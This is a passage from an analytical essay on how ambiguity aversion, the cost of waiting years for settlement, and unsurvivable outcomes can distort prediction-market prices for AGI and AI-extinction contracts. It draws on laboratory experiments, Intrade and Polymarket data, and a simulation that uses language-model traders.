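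The way participants were paid for guessing could inflate the ambiguity premium. They earned €2 for guessing the exact number of white balls and nothing for a near miss, so their best strategy was to name the number they thought most likely. Someone might think that 50 is the most likely number but that low numbers are more probable than high ones. She would guess 50, and her pessimism would count as dislike of ambiguity.

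The premium also became statistically indistinguishable from zero after participants had watched only 15 draws, with each ball returned to the urn. Even then, if six of the draws were white, the true share of white balls could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 68 percent. Forecasters cannot observe a similar series of outcomes for the arrival of AGI.

After each draw, guesses moved only about a third of the way towards the share of white balls seen so far. Forecasters who update this slowly would lag behind if AI progressed faster than they expected. Their probabilities would then look discounted even if they did not dislike unknown odds.

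### Seven traders and no NO contract

The same Frankfurt group, Li and colleagues, also put 98 people into 14 markets of seven and gave each trader five assets and some cash. An asset paid out if the ball drawn from an urn was white. In four markets the traders knew that the urn held 40 white balls and 60 black ones, and in the other ten they knew only that it held 100 balls. Each market ran for 15 two-minute trading periods, with a draw after each. Each known-odds market used the draws from one of the unknown-odds markets, so that luck could not explain a difference within a pair.

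Traders used a continuous double auction, in which anyone can post an offer to buy or sell and anyone else can accept it. They could not borrow, or sell assets they did not own.

Per 100 units of payoff, the median price was about 5 units lower in the unknown-odds markets. After adjustments for the draws, the type of market and the traders' own valuations, the gap was 12.3 units, and in the four matched pairs it was 16.3. One reason to adjust is that someone who knows nothing about the urn would start near 50 percent, while traders in the other markets knew the chance was 40 percent. This difference in beliefs hides part of any discount. But the valuations used in the adjustment already include each trader's measured dislike of ambiguity, so the 12.3-unit gap does not cleanly measure that dislike. Li and colleagues report that their findings held up under other combinations of control variables,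 though the comparison still rests on four control markets.

The traders' individual choices do not easily explain the market gap. Li and Wilde also studied the people in the unknown-odds markets, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The traders' average ambiguity premium began at about 5 units per 100 and vanished after 15 draws, yet the adjusted market gap, averaged over all 15 periods, was more than twice as large. Prices in the unknown-odds markets were mostly below the median trader's own valuation. Trading itself seems to have lowered prices further, perhaps because it was difficult to find a buyer among seven people.

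The asset was also more likely than a YES contract to trade at a discount, because each market contained 35 assets that somebody had to own. Suppose every trader thinks the chance of white is between 30 and 50 percent, follows the worst-case rule and cares only about expected winnings. Each trader then values an asset at 30, because the worst case for its owner is that only 30 percent of the balls are white, and will sell it for anything more. The price therefore falls to 30, ten below the middle of the range.

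On a prediction market, the same traders would start with no contracts. At any price between 30 and 50 cents, none of them would want to buy or sell, so nothing would push the price to the bottom of that range. The experimenters could have approximated this by also giving each trader five assets that paid on black. A trader could then have kept equal numbers of both assets and received 100 for certain from each pair.

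### Three colours in unequal supply

In *Ambiguity and Asset Prices* (2006), Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues ran markets where traders could form such pairs. An urn held 18 balls in three colours, and each colour had its own security, which paid 100 francs (a laboratory currency) if that colour was drawn. Traders knew the number of balls of one colour but not how the rest divided between the other two. About 30 people took part in each session and traded for 15 to 25 minutes per period. They could lose money, and the experimenters dismissed about three per session for running up losses. Drawn balls stayed out of the urn, which limited what traders could learn about the unknown colours.

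A trader who disliked ambiguity could hold equal numbers of the two unknown-odds securities. One of them would pay whenever the ball was not the known colour, and she knew the chance of that. To describe how readily people do this, Bossaerts and colleagues gave each trader a number α, the weight on her worst case, with the rest of the weight on her best case. At α = 1 this is the worst-case rule, and at 0.5 she is neutral. For α between these values, she holds equal numbers as long as the price of one unknown-odds security divided by the price of the other lies between

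(1 − α)/α and α/(1 − α).

At α = 0.6 the limits are 0.67 and 1.5. In a YES and NO market, a trader with the same α who considered every probability possible would not trade when YES cost between 40 and 60 cents.

The experimenters issued the three securities in a ratio of 1 to 2 to 3, so not everyone could hold equal numbers of each. Traders who minded ambiguity less had to own the surplus, and the relative price had to move far enough to attract them. Final holdings fit this account. Under ambiguity, many traders finished with equal numbers of the two unknown-odds securities, while the others held more lopsided positions. Both patterns were weaker when the experimenters reran two sessions with the same draws and disclosed the urn's contents.

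Securities with unknown odds did not generally sell at a discount. In theory, when odds are known, the scarcest security should cost the most relative to its probability and the most plentiful one the least. Prices followed that order in all three sessions where the odds of those two securities were unknown. In four other sessions the scarcest security had known odds, and in two of them a more plentiful security with unknown odds was about as expensive relative to its probability. Ambiguity had raised its price above what the theory for known odds predicts. When one of those two sessions was rerun, prices returned to the predicted order.

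The probabilities in this comparison assume that traders initially thought the two unknown colours equally likely. Bossaerts and colleagues accept that differing beliefs could also explain the results, but consider mixed attitudes to ambiguity the simpler explanation. Either way, the price effect they describe occurs only when the assets are in unequal supply. YES and NO contracts always exist in equal numbers, so less cautious traders in a prediction market have no surplus to absorb.

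### How the trading rule changes the result

*Information Ambiguity, Market Institutions and Asset Prices*, by Bao, Duffy and Zhu, examined uncertainty about the quality of news. Participants knew the average value of an asset and received a signal equal to its true value plus random error. In the first 15 periods they also knew the variance of the error, which measures how noisy the signal is. In the last five they knew only that the variance was between 0.25 and 4.

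If the asset's value has variance v and the signal's error has variance e, the best estimate lies a fraction v/(v + e) of the way from the average to the signal. With v set to 1 for illustration, the fraction is 0.8 for the most reliable signal and 0.2 for the least reliable. An owner who fears the worst will treat bad news as highly reliable and good news as unreliable, so a signal 10 points below average lowers her estimate by 8 points, while one 10 points above raises it by only 2. Someone who gains when the price falls has the opposite worst case and should overreact to good news.

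In a standard urn task, about 67 percent of Bao and colleagues' participants were ambiguity averse, 23 percent were neutral and 10 percent preferred unknown odds. The researchers placed each participant in one of three arrangements. In what they call an individual prediction market, each person forecast the value alone, without trading. In a call market, participants submitted orders that all cleared at one price. The third arrangement was a continuous double auction.

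The overreaction to bad news was strongest among people forecasting alone, weaker in the call market and weakest in the double auction. Individual traders in the double auction still reacted unevenly, but buyers and sellers did so in opposite directions, so their reactions largely cancelled out. Ambiguous signals lowered estimates of the asset's value when people forecast alone but had no evident effect on prices in either market.

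Despite its name, the individual prediction market resembles a forecasting platform such as Metaculus more than an exchange such as Kalshi. This does not imply that Metaculus forecasts carry a larger discount than Kalshi prices, because the overreaction depends on one direction being bad for the forecaster. Metaculus scores forecasters on accuracy, so an early AGI date is no worse for them than a late one, unless they care about the outcome for other reasons.

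Earlier market experiments disagree about the size of the effect. In a 1993 study listed by Bao and colleagues, Sarin and Weber found lower prices for unknown odds in both sealed-bid and double auctions. In 2014, Füllbrunn and colleagues found lower prices in a call market but no evidence of them in a double auction. The Frankfurt markets used a double auction, and prices there did show a discount. In a double auction, sellers' caution can offset buyers' caution, but evidently it doesn't always.

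Ambiguity can lead to a discount, and it can also keep some of the traders' information out of the price, as it did in the laboratory markets of Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis.

### Who feels ignorant about AI

In 1995 Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed that people avoid a bet with unknown odds mainly when something reminds them of how little they know. They called this comparative ignorance. People who priced two urn bets side by side, one with known odds and one with unknown odds, offered more for the one with known odds. The difference largely disappeared when separate groups priced one bet each.

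Comparative ignorance might explain why one urn had three prices in the study by Krahnen and colleagues. The lowest price, €3.65, came when the urn was the last of eleven, each less known than the one before. In the other two series, the urn came first. Comparative ignorance explains the Frankfurt markets less well, because traders there dealt in either the known or the unknown asset, not both, and a gap still appeared. However, every group had first watched trial draws from a known urn, which may have been enough to prompt the comparison.

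The theory also implies that people who feel competent may prefer an uncertain bet in their own field to a bet on chance, as the experiments on football and politics suggested. An AI researcher might then trade an AGI contract readily, while a generalist who does well on elections might avoid it. An exchange that lists AGI next to elections and football encourages people to compare their competence across these fields more than a survey devoted to AI does.

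Confidence of this kind can raise or lower the price, depending on which traders have it. In the earlier market of seven sceptics and three believers, the price was 15.5 cents if all were sure and 17.1 cents if all had a δ of 0.04. It rises to 18.3 cents if the believers are specialists who feel sure and only the sceptics are cautious, and falls to 14.3 cents if the sceptics are the confident specialists. The price moves towards the beliefs of whoever feels competent, so predicting a discount on early AGI requires knowing what the specialists believe.

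On a scored platform, a generalist who felt ignorant and followed the worst-case rule would shift their forecast towards 50 percent. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction through AI shows little sign of this shift. If they had followed the rule, 0.38 percent would have to be the highest probability they considered possible. They may have felt competent, or they may not reason by worst cases. The experiments on comparative ignorance used urns, sports and politics, so applying their findings to AI forecasters is conjecture.

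### From an urn to an AGI contract

The main reason not to subtract 5 or 15 cents from an AGI price is that participants in the laboratory had no equally available opposite bet. Someone who sells her own ticket, or trades an asset that somebody must own, can express caution only by accepting a lower price, whereas a cautious trader on Kalshi can stay out.

The effect of unknown odds on trading is the laboratory finding that carries over best. In the markets of Li and colleagues, unknown odds led to about 2.5 to 2.8 fewer trades per period and widened the gap between the best buying and selling offers by 6 to 7 percent of the price, which would be about 3 cents on a 45-cent contract. Bossaerts and colleagues also saw unusually wide gaps when the odds were unknown, although their traders could form balanced pairs. Both results fit the no-trade range, and neither depends on one side of the bet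 being missing.

Small stakes make the price effects harder to extrapolate. Average earnings were about €26 in the pricing experiment by Krahnen and colleagues, €31 in the Frankfurt markets and $45 in the sessions of Bossaerts and colleagues. Larger sums might make people more cautious. They would also attract traders who look for mispriced contracts. Such traders could not enter a closed market of seven students.

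In all these experiments, somebody had filled the urn and knew what was in it. That knowledge lets researchers measure the discount for unknown odds, but it may also make the discount larger. The results may therefore apply better to a contract on an OpenAI announcement, which insiders might foresee, than to one on the arrival of AGI.

The urn experiments also provide little evidence about rare events. Most of the bets had a chance of about a third or more, so they don't directly show how people price a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe.

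An analyst also can't easily tell from prices how ambiguous an AI contract seems to its traders. Li and colleagues tested two measures that financial researchers use for this purpose: how much a price's volatility varies, and how much the distribution of prices shifts over time. Neither tracked the uncertainty that the experimenters had estimated from traders' guesses about the urn. An erratic AGI price is therefore poor evidence that its traders consider the odds unknowable.

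The sessions lasted two to three hours. Participants in Frankfurt received their money before they left, so the gaps measured there include no compensation for waiting years to be paid.

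## The cost of waiting years for a contract to settle

A trader who buys a contract on AGI before 2030 may wait years to be paid, and her lock-up cost is what the money could have earned in the meantime. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who can buy YES for 50 cents and thinks it is worth 60. Her expected profit is 10 cents whether the contract settles tomorrow or in five years. But 50 cents in a savings account paying 4 percent a year would grow to 61 cents over five years, so she would do better saving the money than buying a five-year contract.

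### Why the expensive side costs more to hold

When YES costs 20 cents, a buyer of YES ties up 20 cents and a buyer of NO ties up 80. Antweiler, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012), showed that this difference can bias the price as well as reduce trading. Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance. If YES sells for 18 cents, its buyers can expect a return of 11 percent. If YES sells for 22 cents, NO costs 78 cents and is worth 80, so its buyers can expect a return of only 2.6 percent. Savings at 4 percent a year would earn about 8 percent over a two-year wait, so traders have a reason to correct the low price but not the high one, even though both are wrong by 2 cents.

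Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, added waiting to Manski's model, in which traders care only about expected winnings. Let b be the amount that a dollar would have grown to by the settlement date. At a YES price of p, a trader with belief q buys YES only if q is above pb, and buys NO only if 1 − q is above (1 − p)b. She stays out when

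1 − (1 − p)b < q < pb.

If b is 1.10 and YES costs 80 cents, she buys YES only if she thinks the event is more than 88 percent likely, and NO only if she thinks it is less than 78 percent likely. The range in which she buys neither extends 8 points above the price but only 2 below it. At a price of 20 cents, the range runs from 12 to 22 percent, so most of it lies below the price. Waiting therefore tends to deter buyers of expensive YES contracts and sellers of cheap ones, which pulls both prices towards 50 cents.

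The pull toward 50 percent depends on what traders believe. Page and Clemen prove that it occurs when lock-up costs are small and beliefs slightly further from 50 percent than the price are more common than beliefs slightly closer to 50 percent. This condition on beliefs usually holds if they cluster around a single value, but it can fail if traders split into two groups with different beliefs.

The ten traders from the earlier examples show both possibilities. If seven of them give the event a 5 percent chance and three give it 40 percent, the price is 15.5 cents with no wait. A wait of 3.5 years, when savings pay 4 percent a year, raises the price toward 50, to 19.9 cents, and reduces the number of contracts traded from 561 to about 335. If three traders give the event 5 percent and seven give it 40, the same wait lowers the price from 29.5 to 27.9 cents, further from 50.

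### Half a million trades on Intrade

Page and Clemen looked for the pull in 512,612 transactions from 1,787 Intrade markets, which opened between 2002 and 2007 and lasted 205 days on average. Because many of the markets depended on each other, such as those on rival candidates for one office, Page and Clemen sorted them into 597 groups and drew ten transactions at random from each. They then estimated how often events happened at each price.

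Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3 percent of the time, 4.7 points less often than the price implied, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4 percent of the time, 7.4 points more often. The errors were larger in political markets, where the frequencies were 10.9 and 92.8 percent, or 9.1 points below and 12.8 points above the prices.

The pull toward 50 percent was stronger more than 100 days before expiry than later. Page and Clemen show this in graphs and a regression but don't state the bias in points for the longer waits. Maresca gives it as 4.7 to 10.9 points, but the 4.7 comes from prices at all distances from expiry, and 10.9 percent is how often political events priced at 20 cents happened. Extending the regression to a two-year wait gives biases of over 30 points for events with a true probability of 5 or 95 percent, which Maresca reasonably considers implausible.

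The pull toward 50 cents on Intrade looks too large for ordinary interest to explain. Page and Clemen tested a simple rule of buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below it. On the later half of the markets, the rule earned 9.55 percent on average. That profit disappears only for a trader who discounts future money at about 25 percent a year. A more elaborate rule, fitted to the earlier half of the markets, earned 5.25 percent, which a 15 percent discount rate cancels. Some traders may be that impatient. People who enjoy betting want their money back so that they can bet again, and a skilled trader who makes 2 percent per trade can earn more than 10 percent in five trades.

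Other results also suggest that waiting was not the only cause of the pull. Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000, but the pull persisted. If savings pay 5 percent, a trader interested only in profit should not buy a contract above 95 cents, or sell one below 5 cents, with a year or more to run, yet people made such trades. Page and Clemen suspect that these traders liked to gamble or wanted to influence the published price. Political markets also had a much stronger pull than sports markets, though they lasted about as long (257 days against 236).

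The strength of the pull in political markets is also unclear. Hassett and Zhong's line for first-day political prices had a slope of 0.95, close to perfect calibration. Page and Clemen's political frequencies imply a slope of about 1.4 between 20 and 80 cents. The two papers cover different years and sample prices from different days, which may explain some of the gap, but nobody appears to have reconciled them.

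### Pricing a near-certain dollar

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, tried to measure the cost of waiting directly on Polymarket. They assume that

price = probability × D,

where D is the value today of a dollar that the exchange will pay at settlement. D equals 1 when payment is immediate and falls as the wait grows. At 4 percent a year it is about 0.96 for one year and 0.87 for 3.5 years. In practice D also reflects the risk that the platform fails and the difficulty of selling early.

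The equation has two unknowns, so Gebele and Matthes looked for contracts whose probability was close to 1. One was NO on "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?", which traded at around 96 cents for months. Buying NO at that price would have returned about 4.2 percent, roughly what savings could have earned over a year, so the price of YES shouldn't be read as a 4 percent chance of the Second Coming. If NO still cost 96 cents with six months left, it offered more than 8 percent a year, and interest alone would not explain why buyers stayed away.

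To find more such contracts, Gebele and Matthes searched Polymarket's archive up to the end of 2025 for markets in which one side had cost at least 90 cents for seven days in a row. They dropped markets in which the price later reversed sharply. They then used the highest remaining prices at each length of time before settlement as an estimate of D.

Contracts priced at 90 cents or more paid out more often than their prices implied, and the gap grew by about 1.7 points for every extra 100 days until settlement. Dividing each price by the estimated D reduced this growth by 48 to 88 percent, depending on which prices were used to estimate D. The reduction was smallest with only the very highest prices, which implied a return of 3.1 percent a year, and largest with a slightly lower set, which implied 6.9 percent. The 88 percent figure probably overstates the effect of waiting, since some contracts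 in the lower set may have been cheaper because their outcomes were in doubt. Estimating D from some events and applying it to others gave similar reductions of 56 to 93 percent.

Dropping the markets with sharp reversals may have inflated the original slope, because it removes favourites that went on to lose and so makes the remaining favourites look underpriced, and a longer wait leaves more time for a reversal. The correction also left most of the calibration error in place, reducing the average squared gap between prices and frequencies by 20 percent for contracts more than 180 days from settlement.

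The returns implied by Polymarket's prices followed interest rates elsewhere only loosely, with a correlation of about 0.37 with lending rates on AAVE, a cryptocurrency lending service, and a weaker one with US Treasury yields. This suggests that D does not mainly reflect forgone interest.

Waiting can lower a contract's price even after the outcome is known. Polymarket pays only after a proposed result has passed a two-hour challenge period, and some holders of winning contracts sell them for 99.9 cents to get their cash sooner. Among the 100 most active buyers of such contracts, the median trade earned an annualized 6.2 percent. These buyers faced almost no uncertainty about the event, but the exchange's smallest price step also keeps the discount from shrinking further.

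### Why YES and NO cannot both carry the discount

Gebele and Matthes's equation cannot hold for both sides of a contract. If the probability is 40 percent and D is 0.87, the equation gives prices of 35 cents for YES and 52 cents for NO, which total 87 cents. The two prices have to sum to about $1 however long the wait, because on Polymarket anyone who holds a YES and a NO can merge them for $1 immediately.

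The equation therefore describes the price at which a trader who is sure of the probability would buy one side. She buys YES below the probability times D. She buys NO when its price is below the probability of NO times D, which means that YES costs more than

1 − (1 − probability) × D.

Between these two prices she does nothing. The table shows them for a wait of 3.5 years at 4 percent.

| Probability of the event | She buys YES below | She buys NO when YES is above |
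|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 12.8 cents |
| 5% | 4.4 cents | 17.2 cents |
| 10% | 8.7 cents | 21.5 cents |
| 30% | 26.2 cents | 39.0 cents |
| 50% | 43.6 cents | 56.4 cents |
| 90% | 78.5 cents | 91.3 cents |
| 100% | 87.2 cents | never |

The gap between the two prices is always 12.8 cents, but its midpoint equals the true probability only when that probability is 50 percent. Gebele and Matthes's estimates avoid the contradiction because they come from the expensive side of near-certain contracts, where the lock-up cost is largest. If a low YES price is still too high because nobody wants to hold NO, dividing it by D would move it further from the true probability.

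### An impossible event at 13 cents

The first row of the table means that an event everyone knows to be impossible can have a YES price of nearly 13 cents. NO then costs about 87 cents, which would grow to $1 in savings over the same 3.5 years, so a trader who buys NO to correct the price earns no more than a saver.

A long wait removes the reason to push the price down from 13 cents, but somebody still has to buy YES for the price to get that high. Such a buyer might like long shots, hold an unusual belief or want a higher number in the headlines. Without such buyers, the price could stay near zero.

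If a YES contract on an AI question costs 15 cents and settles in 3.5 years, a trader who puts the probability anywhere from 2.5 to 17.2 percent has no reason to trade. The price could therefore be as much as 12.5 points above informed traders' estimate, but only about 2 points below it. This makes waiting more likely to raise the price of cheap contracts that pay if AGI comes soon than to lower it. For a contract at 85 cents, the price is more likely to be too low.

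Deadline contracts make NO even less attractive, because YES holders can collect as soon as AGI arrives, while NO holders must wait until the deadline has passed. An expensive YES contract may therefore carry a smaller discount than the one in the table.

Waiting can also distort comparisons between deadlines. At 4 percent interest, traders have no financial reason to bet against an impossible event unless its YES price is above 3.8 cents with one year to go, 7.5 cents with two years or 17.8 cents with five. AGI contracts at those prices would look like a forecast that the chance of AGI rises slowly with later deadlines. The prices would also fall by 3 or 4 cents a year as each deadline approached, even without any news, and an observer could mistake the fall for growing doubt about AI.

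### Paying traders to wait

These figures assume that the exchange pays no interest. Antweiler proposed that the exchange invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect each trader's attitude to risk. Exchanges have since taken the simpler step of paying interest on open positions, Kalshi from October 2024 and Polymarket from September 2025. According to Maresca, Kalshi paid 3.25 percent a year in February 2026 and Polymarket 4 percent. Kalshi can change its rate. Polymarket pays only on selected long-running markets, so a trader has to check whether a particular AI contract qualifies.

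At Kalshi's February interest rate, a trader who could earn 4 percent on savings gives up only 0.75 percent a year. The price ceiling for an impossible event 3.5 years from settlement then drops from 12.8 cents to about 2.5. For a trader who expects 10 percent a year from shares and ignores their risk, it drops only from 28 cents to 20. The remaining bias therefore depends on what the traders who might correct a price would otherwise do with their money.

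Interest on a contract is also less secure than interest on savings. The exchanges calculate it from the contract's current market value, so a trader who pays $500 for contracts that fall to $250 earns interest on only $250. She can still lose the full $500.

Near-certain contracts trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as Gebele and Matthes expected, though the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules. They warn that paying interest only in some markets could lead Polymarket traders to demand a higher return in the others, because a trader can earn 4 percent with little risk by holding both YES and NO in an eligible market. They had not yet seen this effect clearly in the data.

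Polymarket can also shorten the wait itself when exactly one of several outcomes will happen. With three candidates A, B and C, a trader who holds NO on A and NO on B will receive at least $1, and $2 if C wins. Polymarket lets her exchange the two contracts for $1 and a YES contract on C, so only the YES contract stays locked up. Traders can free a larger share of their money in events with more outcomes, and Gebele and Matthes found that the prices of near-certain contracts in those events were closer to $1. Contracts on AGI by successive deadlines don't qualify, because AGI in 2027 would settle several of them as YES. Contracts on the year AGI arrives would qualify if one of them covered every later year and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

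### Language models with a two-year wait

Maresca could not judge the effect of interest from the outcomes of long contracts because too few had settled since the exchanges introduced it. Maresca instead simulated 400 markets, each with ten traders run by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. The prompts gave half the traders a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one. Each trader started with $10,000 and saw 200 random draws made with the event's true probability, which was either 5 or 95 percent. After ten rounds of trading, the traders invested their remaining cash in a safe or a risky asset.

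Contracts settled after either four days or two years. Over two years, the safe asset earned 8 percent and the risky asset had an expected return of 20 percent, while over four days both earned almost nothing. In half the markets of each length, traders also earned interest on their contracts at the safe asset's rate.

| Average result at the end of trading | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
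|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Gap between best buying and selling offers | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait increased the average error by 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83 percent of that increase. When Maresca used the midpoint between the best offers instead of the last trade, the increase was only 0.40 points and could have been due to chance. The wait had a much larger effect on participation. Without interest, the two-year wait cut the share of wealth held in contracts by more than three-quarters, and interest reversed most of that drop.

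Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted a two-year price of 11.5 cents for an event with a 5 percent chance, about 6 points above the traders' average belief. The observed 0.72 points is an increase in the size of errors in either direction, so it isn't directly comparable to a 6-point bias. But if prices had been 6 points too high, the average error would have been at least about 6 points. It was 2.8, so the prediction clearly failed for these traders.

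The failure makes sense if waiting only stops traders from correcting a price. If they can earn 8 percent elsewhere, traders who are sure the probability is 5 percent will ignore any price between 4.6 and 12 cents. The model predicted a price near the top of that range, but the simulated prices stayed closer to the true probability. All of the simulated traders had good information, and none were told to gamble or influence the price, so there was probably little mispricing to leave uncorrected. Real exchanges have some traders who gamble and some who try to influence the price. On Intrade, the average pull was 5 to 7 points at 20 and 80 cents, even though most contracts ran for less than a year.

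Maresca argues instead that distant events are more uncertain and that earlier studies mistook this for bias. Scarce information makes forecasts less accurate, but not necessarily miscalibrated. A forecaster who knows little can give many events a 20 percent chance and be well calibrated if a fifth of them happen. On Intrade, events priced at 20 cents happened less than a fifth of the time.

The simulation is good evidence that a long wait does not by itself produce a large bias. It is weaker evidence about the size of the bias on a real exchange, because language models told to maximise their wealth may not share people's impatience or their taste for long shots. The fall in participation is more likely to apply to real exchanges, since it follows from simple arithmetic and is consistent with Page and Clemen's model. Maresca notes that thin markets are easier to manipulate, and the market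 for a distant AGI contract that pays no interest is likely to be thin.

### Telling waiting apart from unknown odds

Waiting and unknown odds both create a range of prices at which traders do nothing, so their effects can look alike. In the two ten-trader markets, a δ of 4 points moved the prices in the same directions as a 3.5-year wait. Waiting can also produce the jump at 50 cents that Hassett and Zhong treated as the sign of ambiguity. If half the traders know the true probability and the rest have estimates spread evenly around 50 percent, a 3.5-year wait at 4 percent keeps the price at 50 cents for any true probability between about 43 and 57 percent. A graph of outcomes against prices would then jump by nearly 15 points.

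The two causes should respond differently when the conditions of a contract change:

| Contract or change | If waiting causes the pull | If unknown odds cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds, settlement in three years | Pull | No pull |
| Unknown odds, settlement tomorrow | No pull | Pull |
| The exchange starts to pay full market interest | Pull mostly disappears | Pull remains |
| Traders learn the odds but still have to wait | Pull remains | Pull disappears |

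Intrade's last-day prices fit the second row. Locking up money for a single day costs almost nothing, so waiting cannot have caused the break that Hassett and Zhong found there. The contrast between politics and sports also counts against waiting as the only cause. Past seasons are a better guide to the odds of a match than past elections are to the odds of the next election, so a dislike of unknown odds could explain why the pull was stronger in politics. Manipulation, which Page and Clemen suggest, could also explain it.

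Ruling out waiting as an explanation would not establish ambiguity aversion. Bürgi and colleagues found that modest disagreement among traders, combined with a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities, can reproduce the pull in Kalshi's prices without a long wait or a dislike of unknown odds.

Researchers could run a cleaner test, without waiting for AGI, by using the dates when exchanges began paying interest. If lock-up cost was keeping the price of a cheap, distant YES contract high, the price should have dropped soon after Kalshi's announcement in October 2024, and dropped more for contracts with later deadlines. On Polymarket, researchers could compare the contracts that received interest in September 2025 with similar ones that did not. If prices remained distorted in AI contracts but not in equally distant contracts with better-known odds, that would suggest ambiguity was the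 cause.

Contracts on absurd events could help measure how waiting affects prices. Polymarket has listed markets on whether the Earth is flat and whether Jesus will return, and their probabilities are about as close to known as a real market is likely to offer. If an absurd contract and an AI contract settle on the same day and earn the same interest, the YES price of the absurd one shows roughly how much of a low AI price could come from waiting. People may buy absurd contracts as a joke or because of publicity, so this estimate might be too high. An exchange could avoid that problem with a contract on the last digit of a stock index on a future date, which has a known chance of about 10 percent and no obvious appeal to those buyers.

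Maresca's traders all received the same amount of evidence about the event, so the simulation isolated the effect of waiting. An experiment could vary both the wait and traders' knowledge of the odds by repeating the simulation with human traders and giving only half the markets the true probability. It would show how much each factor contributes to the pull and whether each makes the other worse.

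## Contracts on events that nobody would survive to collect on

An extinction contract pays YES holders only if humanity dies out, when nobody would be left to collect. Interest can compensate traders for waiting, but it can't solve this problem. The contract's price is therefore a poor guide to the risk of extinction, even if the traders don't mind unknown odds.

### How the true risk drops out of the price

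Suppose a trader puts the chance of extinction before a contract's deadline at 20 percent, and YES costs 14 cents. On an ordinary contract, YES would be a bargain. On this one, she loses her 14 cents if humanity survives and can't use the payout if it doesn't. NO costs 86 cents and pays $1 if humanity survives. If it doesn't, she is no worse off for having bought NO, because she couldn't have used the 86 cents anyway. So she buys NO, even though she thinks extinction is more likely than the price implies.

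Only the wait limits how far such traders push the price down. Let b again be the amount that a dollar in savings would have grown to by the settlement date. At a YES price of p, money spent on NO becomes $1 if humanity survives, and the same money in savings becomes (1 − p)b. She prefers NO to savings when

p > 1 − 1/b.

Her estimate of the risk doesn't affect this condition, because NO and savings are both useful only if she survives. For a wait of 3.5 years at 4 percent, the limit is 12.8 cents, the same as for an event known to be impossible. If the exchange paid full market interest, profit-seeking traders would sell YES at any price above zero, whether the risk was one in a million or one in three.

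Like a contract on an impossible event, a contract on an event nobody would survive can never pay a living holder, so its price stays above zero only if some people buy for reasons other than profit, such as registering an opinion or publicising the danger. A speculator might buy at 5 cents, planning to sell at 10 after alarming news, but she can do so only if someone with such a reason will buy from her.

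### When some people live to spend the money

A catastrophe with survivors changes the calculation. Let q be the probability that a trader gives the event, and m the value to her of a dollar after the event, relative to a dollar if it doesn't happen. A small purchase of YES gains her 1 − p in the first case and loses her p in the second, so the most she will pay is

p = qm / (qm + 1 − q).

For an event with a 10 percent chance, the formula gives these prices:

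| Usefulness of a dollar after the event | Most she will pay for YES |
|---|---|
| None | 0 cents |
| Half the usual | 5 cents |
| The usual | 10 cents |
| Twice the usual | 18 cents |
| Five times the usual | 36 cents |

This effect favours one side of the contract, whereas a dislike of unknown odds does not. It lowers the price of YES when money would be less useful after the event, and raises it when the event would leave people short of money.

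The second case is insurance. Chen (2026), a Federal Reserve economist, wondered whether AI would replace his entire job within six years. He reasoned that technology stocks would probably gain from huge AI disruption and could partly make up for his lost earnings. A YES contract on that disruption would serve the same purpose, so people in his position might knowingly pay more than the odds justify.

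How far the price of insurance against an AI disaster exceeds the disaster's probability depends on who can sell it. If AI harms some people and enriches others, those who expect to gain can sell the insurance cheaply, which keeps the price near the probability. If the disaster harms everybody, there are few such sellers, so the gap should be larger.

People already trade contracts on survivable risks. The magazine Asterisk counted 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track dangers such as wars and bank failures, with $3.8 billion in total volume and a median of $82,000 per market. It names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries of the markets on the 2026 Iran war. Those companies could use the forecasts without buying contracts, so the volume doesn't show that people buying contracts as insurance raised prices.

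Money could also lose value because everyone becomes rich. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, his side breaks even if the probability of winning is 20 percent. But if a dollar would be half as useful in such a boom, the probability must be above 33 percent for the bet to be worthwhile. Because the usefulness of a dollar can depend on the outcome, a contract on AI-driven abundance could trade below the event's probability, and one on AI-driven unemployment could trade above it.

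### Fourteen percent on Manifold

The best-known extinction contracts use play money. A June 12, 2026 copy of Manifold's *Markets by James Dillard* shows a 14 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, with 814 traders and about 4.2 million in play-money volume. On the same day, Manifold's *Markets by James Bills* put the chance of this happening before 2060 at 12 percent, with 209 traders.

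Read as probabilities, the two prices leave only 2 points of risk for the four decades after 2060. That might be right if most of the danger comes before 2060, but traders have little reason to keep the two prices consistent. If play money could earn 4 percent a year in other bets, selling YES and holding to the deadline would beat those bets only at prices above 73 cents for the 2060 contract and 94 cents for the 2100 one.

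Ihor Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several such contracts, including one on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the applicable markets correctly. A Manifold user replied that the contracts amount to polls weighted by play money, since traders in many of them can't benefit from YES.

The Manifold user jack created another contract, on human extinction from any cause before 2030, and wrote that the incentives that normally make prediction markets accurate work against accuracy here. Jack also pointed out that this contract traded below one on AI wiping out humanity, although extinction from any cause includes extinction by AI. A trader could normally profit from such a mistake by buying YES on the broader event and selling YES on the narrower one, but here the YES shares are worthless because nobody would survive to collect on them.

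Jack found one case in which YES holders could collect. If everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, the contract would resolve YES because it counts only biological humans.

### Points that nobody can take away

Forecasters on Metaculus don't buy contracts, but they face the same problem. According to a note on a question about whether Metaculus would still exist in 2030, answering 99 percent would earn the most points whatever the true chance, because a platform that no longer existed couldn't deduct points. The note included a request to forecast in good faith anyway.

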